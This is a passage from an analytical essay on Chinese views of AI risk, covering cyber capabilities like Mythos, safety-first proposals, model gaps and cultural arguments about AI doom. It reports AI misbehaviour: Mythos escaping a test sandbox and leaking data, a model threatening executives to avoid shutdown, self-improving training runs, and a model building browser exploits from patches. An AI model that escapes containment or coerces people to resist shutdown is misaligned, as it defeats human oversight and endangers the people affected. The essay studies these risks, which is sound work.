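Zhou Hongyi, the 360 founder who used the slogan in 2023, made the most explicit argument that falling behind leaves China exposed. Shen (2026), in *Mutually assured disruption?*, reports that Zhou, speaking in Beijing on 24 June, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon". Zhou said it had made finding software flaws a hundred times faster, and that American organisations could use it to search Chinese systems for weaknesses while Chinese defenders could not even look at it. He called this "one-way transparency" and wanted a Chinese equivalent of Mythos that would deter attacks as nuclear weapons do.

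China-based analysts at the consultancy IDC described the danger in more detail. In an analysis translated by ChinaTalk, they pointed out that Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies run a lot of open-source software in which Mythos had already found serious flaws. Glasswing members could learn about a flaw and repair it quickly, but Chinese companies had to find it themselves, which cost more and left them open to attack for longer.

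The government shares the concern. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities that threatened China's critical infrastructure (Martin 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Bloomberg reported that officials privately feared Mythos could become an offensive weapon and resented having no access to it even for ordinary purposes (relayed in The Next Web, *China champions open AI to the world*).

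This is good evidence for the premise about exposure. A rival gained a capability that could damage China, decided who might use it for defence, and left China out. China was only months behind, but the lag still mattered. The harm, however, remained only a possibility. Chen did not claim that anyone had used either model against China, and Martin notes that reports of software flaws had reached record levels by September without a matching rise in attacks. Some of the benefits of Glasswing also reach China, since a repair to an open-source library such as FFmpeg is available to everyone who uses it, though this doesn't help software that only Chinese companies use.

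Mythos supports the premise about defence less clearly. At the same event, Zhou presented Tulongfeng, his own tool for finding flaws, which he called "China's version of Mythos". He admitted that Chinese models were still 20 to 30 percent behind in basic capability, but said that 360 had made up the difference by combining them with security experts, databases and automated tools. The company said the tool had found 3,432 flaws, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105. If it works as well as he says, China can defend itself without matching the best American model, and falling behind is less dangerous than his speech implied. If it doesn't, the speech was partly an advertisement. Zhou said that China could not wait until its models caught up, which is a sound reason to start on defence early but a weaker reason to race to build the most advanced models.

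Deterrence is a doubtful reason for building a Chinese Mythos. Nuclear deterrence works between a few governments that can usually tell who has attacked them. But Zhou complained that Mythos had "democratised" cyberattacks, and a threat of retaliation from Beijing does little to frighten an anonymous criminal. In September, Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used its Claude model to find previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and said that two of the operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

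### How the Mythos case supports limits

The same facts support limits on models like Mythos. Chen warned that such systems drastically reduce the skill and money an attacker needs. If so, each new one adds to the danger for China as well as its rivals, whichever country built it, unless its owner restricts access. If a Chinese laboratory let anyone download a model as capable as Mythos, Chinese companies could use it to defend themselves, but criminals could also use it to attack them.

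Some Chinese observers accepted this reasoning when Anthropic applied it. A cybersecurity researcher using the pseudonym Wen'an told the technology outlet X.PIN that it made sense to let large companies examine their own systems before others got the model. An opinion piece in GeekPark, a publication for entrepreneurs, defended the restricted release, arguing that opening up the capability could set off a chain of disasters. A less generous article in its sister publication, Founder Park, imagined Anthropic collecting "protection money" from companies that wanted to be safe from flaws the model could find. Both reactions are compatible with limiting access, but the second raises the question of who should administer the limit.

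Chinese companies would find such a limit awkward because they have built their international reputation on open models. In DigiChina's forum on the Shanghai conference, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China observes that the risks of releasing open models grow as the models become more powerful, but she concludes from Xi's speech that he isn't ready to give up open source. In the same forum, Rebecca Arcesati mentions reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to some Chinese models, though she can't tell whether officials are worried about dangerous behaviour or about losing know-how.

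Mythos also raised the problem of controlling the system itself. During testing it escaped from a restricted computing environment and leaked information to the open internet. A Chinese copy might do the same, since Chinese ownership would not make it easier to control. Mythos is a reason to raise *F*, because it shows how a lag can leave a country exposed. It is equally a reason to raise *d*, because a hurried attempt to copy it would produce another system that its makers might fail to contain. The two governments could reduce both *F* and *d* without giving up their defences, by keeping such models away from the public and sharing fixes for the flaws they find.

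### Zeng Yi's case for putting safety first

Zeng Yi argued for putting safety first in the February 2026 interview in China Daily. He said a superintelligence might develop its own goals, and because it would be so capable, even a small mismatch between those goals and human values could grow into a catastrophe. He said developers should not lower safety guardrails just because the guardrails might reduce a model's abilities, and concluded that rushing for quick success could leave humanity in an irreversible situation.

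Irreversibility is the important part of his case. A country that falls behind can catch up, as Chinese companies have largely done since 2023, but nobody can undo the loss of human control over a superintelligence. This makes *C* very large compared with *F*, so even a tiny *d* justifies caution.

Zeng also doubts that current methods would work. Developers now train models largely by having people rate their answers and rewarding the kinds they prefer. He expects this to fail with a system more intelligent than its raters, and hopes instead that AI can develop empathy and moral intuition by itself. This is the most speculative part of his argument, since nobody knows how to build such a system. An AI with its own morals might also refuse human orders for what it considered good reasons, which would conflict with the official demand that AI always remain under human control.

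Zeng partly anticipates the obvious objection that a Beijing scientist's appeal to China won't slow American companies down. He says one country may be able to create the first superintelligence alone, but making it safe for everyone will take global cooperation. He adds that the countries with the most advanced AI have the greatest duty to prevent a reckless race. That duty falls on China too, but he doesn't say what China should do if the United States refuses.

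However, Zeng's proposal would require China to give up less than the reply assumes. He distinguishes superintelligence from general-purpose AI at or near the human level, which he regards as a tool with broad prospects. A country could refrain from building superintelligence and still develop general-purpose AI for its factories and hospitals. It would still face the danger that a rival builds a superintelligence, but if Zeng is right about control, the rival would have no safe way to use it.

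Zeng also thinks AI is dangerous before it reaches superintelligence. In his 2023 paper *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*, he argues that present systems do not understand people or death and can fail in ways nobody predicts. He calls these risks more pressing than the distant ones. A ban on superintelligence alone would not remove them.

### Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law

Unlike Zeng, who puts safety first, Zhou Bowen wants safety to keep pace with capability. He first proposed his 45-degree law at the World AI Conference in July 2024. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which Zhou co-wrote, calls the present state of the field "crippled AI" because developers add safety measures only after building a model and finding its weaknesses.

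The paper marks two boundaries on Zhou's graph, in the region where capability exceeds safety. "Red lines" enclose possible catastrophes, such as AI systems that copy themselves, seek power or deceive people. A "yellow line" comes earlier, as a warning, and models that cross it would need much stricter checks than the basic tests required below it. Most developers could therefore work freely until their models approached a dangerous level, which makes the law more practical than the slogan.

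Zhou considers excessive caution harmful. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) explains that the law permits short-term departures from the line, but that progress should not stay above or below it for long. Too much weight on safety would hold back development and industry. Supporters of the development-first view can easily accept this half of the law.

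A 45-degree line between safety and capability is meaningful only if both are measured in the same unit, and nobody has such a unit. Changing the scale of one axis changes which models lie on the line, so a company could choose tests that let it claim to comply. Equal rates of progress also wouldn't close an existing gap. If capability is at 60 and safety at 30, and each rises by 10, the gap is still 30. Safety would have to advance faster than capability for some time.

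Lu's reply to calls for a halt also applies to holding capability back until safety catches up. People learn to govern AI by studying it, so a country that stops building advanced models may learn more slowly how to make them safe. The argument has some merit, since researchers can hardly test defences against deception on a model too weak to deceive. But it justifies building models for study, not releasing them before the studies are finished.

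Zhou's principle has spread further than the practice he recommends. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on AI systems that act in the physical world, adopts the principle for laboratories and power plants, where a mistake may be hard to reverse, and calls its requirements an operational necessity. But Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026) reports that in June 2026, almost two years after announcing the principle, Zhou was still urging China in the internet regulator's magazine to stop treating safety as an afterthought.

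### Zhang Yaqin's 10 percent

Zhang Yaqin, a professor at Tsinghua University and former president of Baidu, told the China Development Forum in Beijing that AI developers should spend 10 percent of their funds on studying risk, Yicai reported. He considered the risks of existing models manageable, since most worked only with software and their main faults were errors and false information. He expected the danger to grow quickly once AI controlled robots and drones or connected to the human brain, and again once it spread through economic, financial and military systems.

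The proposal largely avoids the choice between racing and stopping. Suppose that moving a tenth of the budget to safety raises China's chance of falling behind by 5 percentage points. With the earlier figures, this adds an expected loss of 0.05 × 20 = 1, which would be offset if the spending lowered the chance of catastrophe by only 0.1 percentage points. Someone who thinks the expected loss from a six-month halt is far too high could accept this smaller one.

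A company short of advanced chips would reply that losing a tenth of its resources hurts it more than it hurts a rich American competitor. That supports applying the rule to everyone, and Zhang addressed the rule to developers in general. A bigger problem is that a budget doesn't guarantee a result. Companies could count content filters or ordinary security work as research on risk, and if the main problems of control need decades of work, 10 percent a year may not support enough of it in time.

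### Ding Xuexiang's warning about competition

Ding Xuexiang's "gray rhino" warning of January 2025 was about the same problem between countries, but its two English versions differ. MIRI quotes him as saying "reckless competition", while the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025) has "disorderly competition". The first wording implies that countries need to slow down, while the second may call only for common rules, under which they could keep competing as fast as before.

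The rest of his answer is consistent with both readings. Ding compared AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver would not feel safe accelerating without knowing that the brakes worked. Unlike the slogan, the comparison makes safety a condition of developing AI quickly, but it still treats speed as the aim. He also said that China would not engage in "excessive international competition" and that it was developing AI mainly to modernise its economy and improve people's lives. A government that kept strictly to those aims would have less reason to match every American model, though it would still have to worry about models like Mythos.

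Advocates of putting development first reply that good brakes on one car don't help much if the other drivers have none. Ding's answer was to give the United Nations a central role in writing strong rules for all countries, citing its experience with nuclear safety and biosecurity. International inspectors visit nuclear sites to check what governments have declared, but the treaty against biological weapons has no inspection system. If a slowdown followed the biological model, China would have to guess whether American laboratories had stopped, and *q* would stay high. The consulate's account of Ding's answer doesn't mention inspection.

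## The claim that it is too early to worry about catastrophe

Someone who expects catastrophe only in the far future can set *d* close to zero and conclude that China should go fast. People who say it is too early to worry may mean that China is too far behind the United States for the danger to concern it, or that the technology is too weak to be dangerous in any country. Measuring the gap between Chinese and American models tests only the claim about China's lag, because the two countries could be level and still be either near a catastrophe or far from one.

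### The pause letter in China

The main reason Zhou Hongyi gave for dismissing the pause letter in March 2023 was that China was, by his estimate, two years behind GPT-4. Jiang reported that Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and hundreds of others had signed the letter.

Zhou's arithmetic was correct. The letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so a Chinese company two years short of that level could have kept working during a six-month pause without reaching the limit. If its American rivals had made no progress and Chinese progress had continued at the same rate, the pause would have helped China catch up, shrinking the gap from 24 months to about 18.

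This makes the reaction of China's largest technology companies puzzling. A photo caption in China Daily's *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023) reports that leading companies did not want a pause or slowdown and promised more work on responsible AI instead. The caption doesn't name the companies or give their reasons. They may have expected to learn from American advances, or feared that Chinese regulators would take up the idea and make them pause too. They could have had either motive whether they thought a catastrophe was near or distant.

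The editorial under that caption, published in a state newspaper, endorsed a pause in the same week that the companies rejected one. It called for a "suspension button" for giant AI systems and argued that nothing else would keep them from becoming uncontrollable.

Several Chinese experts, including Huang Tiejun, had signed the letter. Their reasons varied, according to the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*. A signatory surnamed Cai said that people who expected decades of slow progress were wrong and that "we only have a couple of years". He also thought people could not just pray that a smarter AI would keep its compassion for humans. Another signatory disagreed with parts of the letter but hoped big companies would coordinate better, and he worried about jobs. Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean at the University of Hong Kong, discussed giving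 universities a semester to decide how students should use ChatGPT. Of these three, only Cai clearly feared catastrophe.

China's lag also gave it no protection if an American system escaped control. Zhou forecast that some version between GPT-6 and GPT-8 would become conscious, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. By that forecast, it is no longer too early to worry about catastrophe, though Zhou may have changed his mind and there is no agreed test for consciousness.

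### The present gap

The two-year lag Zhou described has shrunk to months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones. He took the best open model's score and found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten it. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

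The figure depends on the day it is measured. When Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. It then grew by a day every day, because no stronger open model appeared. The choice of test matters even more. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a much longer lag on private ones, whose questions are not public. Developers can't train a model on those questions, so private tests are probably the better guide to real ability.

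Cyber skills deserve separate measurement because they are already dangerous. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported results for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026. The best open model was GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two slightly older Chinese models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that the gap between open-weight models and the frontier had narrowed since 2025, when it was 6 to 10 months.

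| Source | What it compares with the best closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on private tests | 8 to 10 months |
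| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These studies compare open models with closed ones, which is only a rough substitute for comparing China with the United States. The substitute works fairly well because the strongest open models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. But a Chinese company may have a closed model that is better than its open ones, and Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

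Estimates of the AI gap between China and the US are less informative in percentages than in months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap was 15 percent early in the year, 9 percent in May and about 3 percent by October. It also cites Stanford University's figure of 2.7 percent for March. The two sources evidently use different tests, since their figures for the spring differ so much. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that China had been two to three years behind before the Chinese company DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind, or roughly one generation of models.

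The gap between American and Chinese models could widen again. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (She Zongming, 2026) describes two months in the autumn when American companies released one flagship after another, Chinese companies released only small, fast models, and people in China asked whether their country's models were finished. Anthropic had just strengthened its defences against distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. She Zongming argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released despite those defences, disproves the idea that Chinese progress is all distillation. A month later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that the lag could reach nine months. China is also short of chips. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United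 States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China.

Chinese progress may depend partly on American progress, which complicates Zhou's arithmetic about a pause. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other channels. If American laboratories stopped, the part that comes from the United States would stop growing, and Chinese companies would catch up more slowly than simply subtracting months suggests.

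Even a ten-month lag behind American laboratories is too short for Chinese laboratories to leave catastrophic risks to others. When an American laboratory finds a dangerous ability in its newest model, a Chinese laboratory will probably have a model with the same ability within a year. GLM-5.3 can already do serious damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which researchers gave the model security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to build successful attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

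### Doubts about language models

Even if China's lag is no longer a reason not to worry, the technology might still be too weak to cause a catastrophe. Large language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, and Chinese scientists have disagreed about how far that method can go. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collects statements from leading researchers who thought it could not produce human-level general AI by itself.

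Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and was among the bluntest, compared China's achievements with large models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal was to reach the moon. He complained that the models can't reason about causes or mathematics, and that nobody can interpret how they work. Zhang Yaqin said that the models don't truly understand the physical world. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, said that they reason poorly and don't know when or why they are wrong. These opinions were probably sincere, since Hannas and colleagues also identified 24 papers by Chinese researchers on such weaknesses, and Zhu and Zhang had each co-written at least one.

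The Jamestown Foundation reports that Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration of China, called large models overhyped and said there was still a "significant gap" before they could serve as production tools. Mei Hong similarly complained about exaggerated successes.

Later results have made Sun's doubt outdated. By April 2026, frontier models could do weeks of an expert team's coding work in hours. Developers now also use Chinese models heavily. On one platform, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed about 85 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, in 30 days.

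The doubts about reasoning now look almost as weak. In January 2025 Hannas and colleagues argued that language models lacked a core "reasoning engine", and suggested using them for cover letters and travel itineraries. But a model that can turn a software patch into a working attack has to reason through many connected steps, whether or not it contains such an engine. Zhang's point about the physical world is also somewhat weaker than it was. In Epoch AI's furniture assembly test, models interpret photographs of partly built IKEA products. The best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, though interpreting a photograph is still much easier than building the furniture.

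Other doubts remain reasonable. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which six models attempted 11 realistic tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. The researchers concluded that AI could not yet automate their jobs. No one has settled, either, whether language models can reach general AI without another method, such as learning through a robot body or imitating the structure of the brain.

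This last doubt is about how to reach general AI, and most of the scientists who raised it are trying to build general AI themselves. Zhu leads a state-backed programme to do so. Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu, thought that larger models would keep improving but might not be enough to reach general AI, and his company went on to build GLM-5.3. If these scientists are right, general AI will still come, but it may take longer than American laboratories expect.

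The system Zhu wants, which could invent its own tasks and act on its own values, might also be harder to control. He hopes to make it safe by giving it values that match those of its users, but that would work only if he could check that it had adopted them. His complaint that nobody can interpret large models is also one of the main reasons other people fear them. This weakness may make the models less useful, but it doesn't necessarily make them less dangerous, because engineers who can't tell why a model behaves as it does will struggle to predict when it will fail to follow instructions.

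### Doubts about the economic payoff

Some Chinese economists doubt that AI will do much for growth soon. Wu Xiaoying of Peking University compares the situation to the Solow paradox, named after the American economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The Tencent Research Institute, part of one of China's largest technology companies, found that much of the growth linked to AI came from investment in AI rather than from higher productivity. Xu Chenggang, an economist at Stanford, expects AI to have a limited effect unless China also revives consumer spending and its property sector. Property accounts for roughly a third of the economy, compared with less than 1 percent for AI spending.

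Others worry about waste. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned that a rush into AI by every province could lead to overcapacity and bad debts. In July 2025, Xi asked officials whether every province should be developing AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He was complaining about duplication within China, and could still want the country as a whole to develop AI quickly.

In May 2023 Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, called stagnation the greatest danger for humanity. Six months later, the Jamestown Foundation reports, he said that developing one foundation model after another was "a tremendous waste of social resources". Baidu already had such a model, so discouraging new competitors would have suited the company. But his remarks also show that someone can put development first without wanting everybody to build frontier AI.

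Doubts about AI's power and doubts about its benefits affect the case for speed differently. Take the earlier figures, with *q* at 0.5, *F* at 20 and *C* at 1,000, and suppose that going fast adds 0.8 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. The expected loss is then 10 from slowing down and 8 from going fast, so China should go fast. Now suppose that AI is weaker than expected, which halves both the loss from falling behind and the added chance of catastrophe. The expected losses fall to 5 and 4, so China should still go fast. A general doubt about AI makes the choice less important without favouring either option.

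If the economic payoff alone is disappointing, *F* drops to 10 but *d* stays the same, because a model can break into a power grid without raising national productivity. The loss from slowing down is now 5 and the loss from going fast is still 8, so China should slow down. Doubts about the payoff therefore weaken the development-first view more than they weaken the warnings. These doubts have less effect on people like Zhou Hongyi, who mainly fear that a rival's AI will leave China exposed to attack, because that part of *F* doesn't depend on growth.

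### Alibaba's plans for machine thinking

Some executives expect AI to become enormously powerful and want to build it anyway. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told the company's annual cloud conference in September 2026 that machines did less than 3 percent as much thinking as humans, and he described a future in which they did 1,000 times as much. In its press release about the conference, Alibaba (2026) also announced that it was training its next model, Qwen 4. Wu set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032.

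The company also reported progress in recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps improve itself. Its Qwen3.8-Max model ran experiments on its own training for a month without human help. After 33 rounds, its score on a widely used index had risen from 40 to 45. The gain is modest, but people who fear loss of control pay particular attention to self-improvement because humans check less of the work at each step. AP's *China's Alibaba Unveils New Powerful Chip And Ambitious AI Model Plans* (2026) notes that the announcement came as American AI leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, were calling for a slowdown.

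Wu's speech is imperfect evidence of what he believes about superintelligence. He compared amounts of thinking, not its quality, he gave no date for the thousandfold increase, and his company sells computing power. He also didn't rank the dangers of AI. Still, he can hardly defend Alibaba's plans by saying that the technology is too weak to matter. Zhou Hongyi is a clearer case, because he forecast a conscious new species in 2023 and still put development first. Evidence that powerful AI is close would probably not persuade either man to slow down, and it might make them hurry.

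### Zhang Yaqin and Andrew Yao on preparing early

In 2024 remarks published by his institute, Tsinghua AIR, Zhang Yaqin guessed that true general AI might be ten or even twenty years away. But he rejected the idea that engineers should finish the technology before governments regulate it, because by then it could be too late. He considered the threat to human survival as serious as that from nuclear weapons and pandemics. He also wanted governments to register the most capable systems and to be able to shut down every copy of one that crossed a red line.

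His position is consistent because preparation takes time. If general AI arrives in 2034 and safety research takes fifteen years, researchers should have started in 2019. If it arrives in 2044, they could start as late as 2029. It is too early to worry only if the danger is further away than the time needed to prepare for it, and nobody knows how long preparation will take. People who say it is too early usually estimate when the danger will arrive but not how long it will take to prepare for it.

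Andrew Yao, the dean of Tsinghua's College of AI and the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, disagrees that it is too early to worry. According to the Jamestown Foundation, he warned of "existential risks" from large models and cited one that had already tried to avoid being shut down by sending threatening emails to company executives.

The behaviour came from a test, so it can't show how often a model in ordinary use would do the same. Researchers who run such tests usually give the model a strong reason to resist and an easy way to do it. But the example is a good answer to the claim that the technology is too weak. The model didn't need to be a general AI or understand the physical world to work out that a threat might keep it running. A more capable model in the same situation might use a method its operators wouldn't notice.

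### The April 2026 statement

Yao and Zhang also helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. The fifth meeting, held in London in April 2026, produced a joint statement, which appears in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The participants predicted that within a year, criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors with very few resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities previously limited to states. They thought some damage was already likely because preparation had lagged, but that urgent action could still limit it.

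They expected biological weapons to follow more slowly. In two years, AI systems had gone from performing well below experts with doctorates to outperforming them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. The participants warned that if this trend continued, many more people might soon be able to attempt mass-casualty attacks. Such an attack would be a catastrophe, and it could happen without anyone losing control of an AI, because the model could be following a terrorist's instructions.

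The statement is therefore stronger evidence about misuse than about loss of control, which it lists as a future risk. The participants argued that the unpreparedness now visible in cybersecurity should be a warning about increasingly autonomous systems. This is a fair point about governments' habits, but it doesn't establish when a model might escape its operators.

Halfway through the year, the forecast about cyberattacks looked plausible. At the end of October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that AI's cyber risks had "started to materialize" with a wave of critical software flaws, and he cited a report that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain. These flaws do not prove that small groups have acquired a state's abilities. The Firefox test is closer to what the participants had in mind, since anyone can download GLM-5.3 and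 most criminals could afford $1,000.

The statement's main remedy would affect Chinese companies in particular. Governments and developers would set, in a legal agreement, the levels of cyber capability that trigger testing and, where necessary, a delay before release. The participants considered this especially important for open-weight models, because a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

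Moonshot took a step in this direction on its own. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company measured the model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. Moonshot evidently didn't think it was too early to worry about that danger. But the protection may not last. The April statement describes the safeguards on open-weight models as fragile and says that people routinely get around them.

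## The claim that doomsday warnings are a Western story and the state can keep control

Two arguments common in China could lead even someone who expects dangerous AI soon to see no cause for alarm, because neither depends on a forecast about the technology. According to the cultural argument, the fear of machines turning on their makers is a product of Western religion and fiction. According to the institutional argument, a state that can cut networks, license models and arrest operators need not fear losing control. Both appear in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a report by Lily Kuo of the New York Times.

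The two arguments are in tension, because if machines rebelled only in stories, the government would not need a plan for switching one off.

### The cultural argument

The fullest version of the cultural argument starts with religion. Christianity has a creator whose creatures disobey him, and a final day of judgment. Western novelists and film-makers retold that story with machines and other artificial beings, from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* in 1818 to *The Terminator*, and the engineers who now warn of extinction grew up with it. On this account, people in China have no such story in mind and see AI as one more tool.

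A writer for Asia Times called fear of AI "largely a Western phenomenon" and "virtually absent in Asia", where ageing societies want machines to take over tedious work. In *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, Lin (2026) reported the narrower claim that people in China regard loss of control as a purely American problem.

The warnings have had little effect on everyday conversation. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, now warns that AI may replace humanity, but according to Old North Whale Review's *Why the West Fears AI and China Doesn't*, his warnings have rarely prompted serious discussion in China. People there talk about jobs and efficiency instead, and some sell courses to anxious office workers.

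Religion is a doubtful explanation for this. China has had apocalyptic movements too, such as the White Lotus sects, whose followers awaited a future Buddha and the end of a corrupt age. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) offers more immediate causes. Chinese consumers already ride in driverless taxis and use mostly free AI models, and many have watched technology transform their country within a lifetime. Officials who promote AI as an economic engine may also be silencing pessimists.

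Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, suggested another cause of the calm. Thorbecke (2026) reported in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Xu wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that American companies were debating. If Xu is right, the calm should fade as Chinese models improve, whereas a difference rooted in religion should last.

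The scarcity of public warnings about AI in China is also poor evidence that people there don't fear it. Reprisals have made criticism of state surveillance rare in China, according to Lawfare. Witnesses saw police question a man dressed as a surveillance camera at a Halloween parade in Shanghai in 2023. Surveillance is probably a more sensitive subject than superintelligence, but people who worry about AI also have reason to be careful about what they say.

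### The same fears in Chinese

China has its own stories about artificial beings. In the *Liezi*, a Daoist classic, an inventor shows a king an artificial man that sings and dances. When it winks at the king's concubines, the king is so angry that he wants to execute the inventor. More recently, Chinese science-fiction writers such as Chen Qiufan and Xia Jia have written about AI, as the Berggruen Institute's *AI narratives in contemporary Chinese science fictions report* shows.

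Chinese scientists are a better test of the cultural argument than novelists. Zhang Bo and Huang Tiejun, for example, had both warned about uncontrollable machines by 2022. The worried scientists include prominent figures such as Huang and Zhou Bowen, who run state-backed laboratories that Logogram describes as anchors of AI research in Beijing and Shanghai. Senior scientists in China are raising the fear with Chinese colleagues, so it cannot come only from a Western upbringing.

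Their warnings don't show that China produced the idea independently, since Huang for one drew on Turing. Chinese newspapers have also taken their scenarios from abroad. In the Global Times article *驯服AI,用技术对抗技术风险* (2023), Chen Zishuai and Yi Wen retold the story of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. They explained that an AI in a military system might make the same mistake as the computer. They also described an example by the American-based computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask an AI to solve global warming and it decides that the best method is to eliminate humans.

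The Chinese experts in that article disagreed about the danger, but none of them dismissed it as Western. Pan Helin of Zhejiang University said the end of humanity was far too remote. Li Xiaodong of Tsinghua accepted that AI could end humanity, compared the risk to the nuclear problem and said the outcome would depend on human choices. Li Zheng, of an international relations research institute, said people must not let AI evolve on its own and wanted worldwide regulation of dangerous research.

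State media were still reporting such warnings in September 2026, though a newspaper can report a foreign warning without endorsing it. The Global Times reported that three Anthropic researchers thought out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated by Cowhig, 2026, in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*).

A few days later, a blog post by a Chinese engineer about his fears went viral. Liu Shengyu works at DeepSeek on kernels, the low-level code that makes AI run efficiently on chips. In the post, which Irene Zhang (2026) translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, he expected AI to match his work within six months or a year. He thought slowing down would achieve nothing because other companies would carry on, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Liu worries mainly about who will own the best AI, and he wants everyone to have it cheaply.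 His post is good evidence of dread in China but weaker evidence of a fear that machines will disobey. He also broke off a remark about communism because he was worried about censors.

Even if every warning had come from the West, that would not make the warnings false. The Communist Party accepts Marxism even though Marx was German. The origin of a fear does affect how much its popularity counts as evidence. If Californian engineers are frightened because of films they saw as children, a thousand frightened engineers are little better evidence than ten. Their arguments and experiments still need an answer, including the test Andrew Yao cited, in which a model threatened executives to avoid being shut down. Western stories might even add to the danger in China, because a Chinese model trained on many tales of rebellious machines could imitate those machines whatever its makers believe.

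### Dong Ting on AI's greatest risk

In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong Ting (2025), a researcher at Tsinghua University, makes a more careful argument about where fears of AI come from. She answers the title's question by saying that nobody can convince everyone which risk is greatest, whether mass unemployment, algorithmic discrimination, a takeover by superintelligence or something no one has heard of yet. She calls AI risk "constructed", meaning that governments and companies first settle on a story about danger and then work out the technical threats from it.

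She argues that American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" makes American companies look like both the source of danger and essential partners in controlling it, and that Europeans emphasise ethics, which suits their experience as regulators. She treats China the same way, and describes its phrase "AI safety is a global public good" as a challenge to Western dominance. People who call the warnings a Western story usually exempt China from this analysis.

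Dong asks why even survival can't unite humanity if AI is truly an existential threat. When Hinton told a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI might threaten human survival, scientists and officials from many countries nodded gravely, but their countries then went back to competing. She concludes that defining the risk has itself become a form of competition.

A simpler explanation is that each country may gain by carrying on while the others stop, so all of them can race towards a danger they sincerely fear. Climate change, which Dong contrasts with AI, supports this explanation. She says it has measurable indicators and an increasingly solid scientific consensus, yet governments still struggle to cooperate on it.

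Dong's article does not support dismissing catastrophic risk. She writes that "acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality", and she considers technical research, contingency plans and practical safeguards essential. By contrast, Zhou Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, accuses all parties of scrambling to "manufacture risk narratives", which makes the danger sound invented.

She proposes letting different systems of governance compete and learn from each other, without one comprehensive agreement. That is reasonable for dangers such as algorithmic discrimination, where bad governance mainly harms the people who live under it. It works less well for loss of control, because one country's failure could harm everyone.

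### Su Ruolin and Jia Kai on the nuclear comparison

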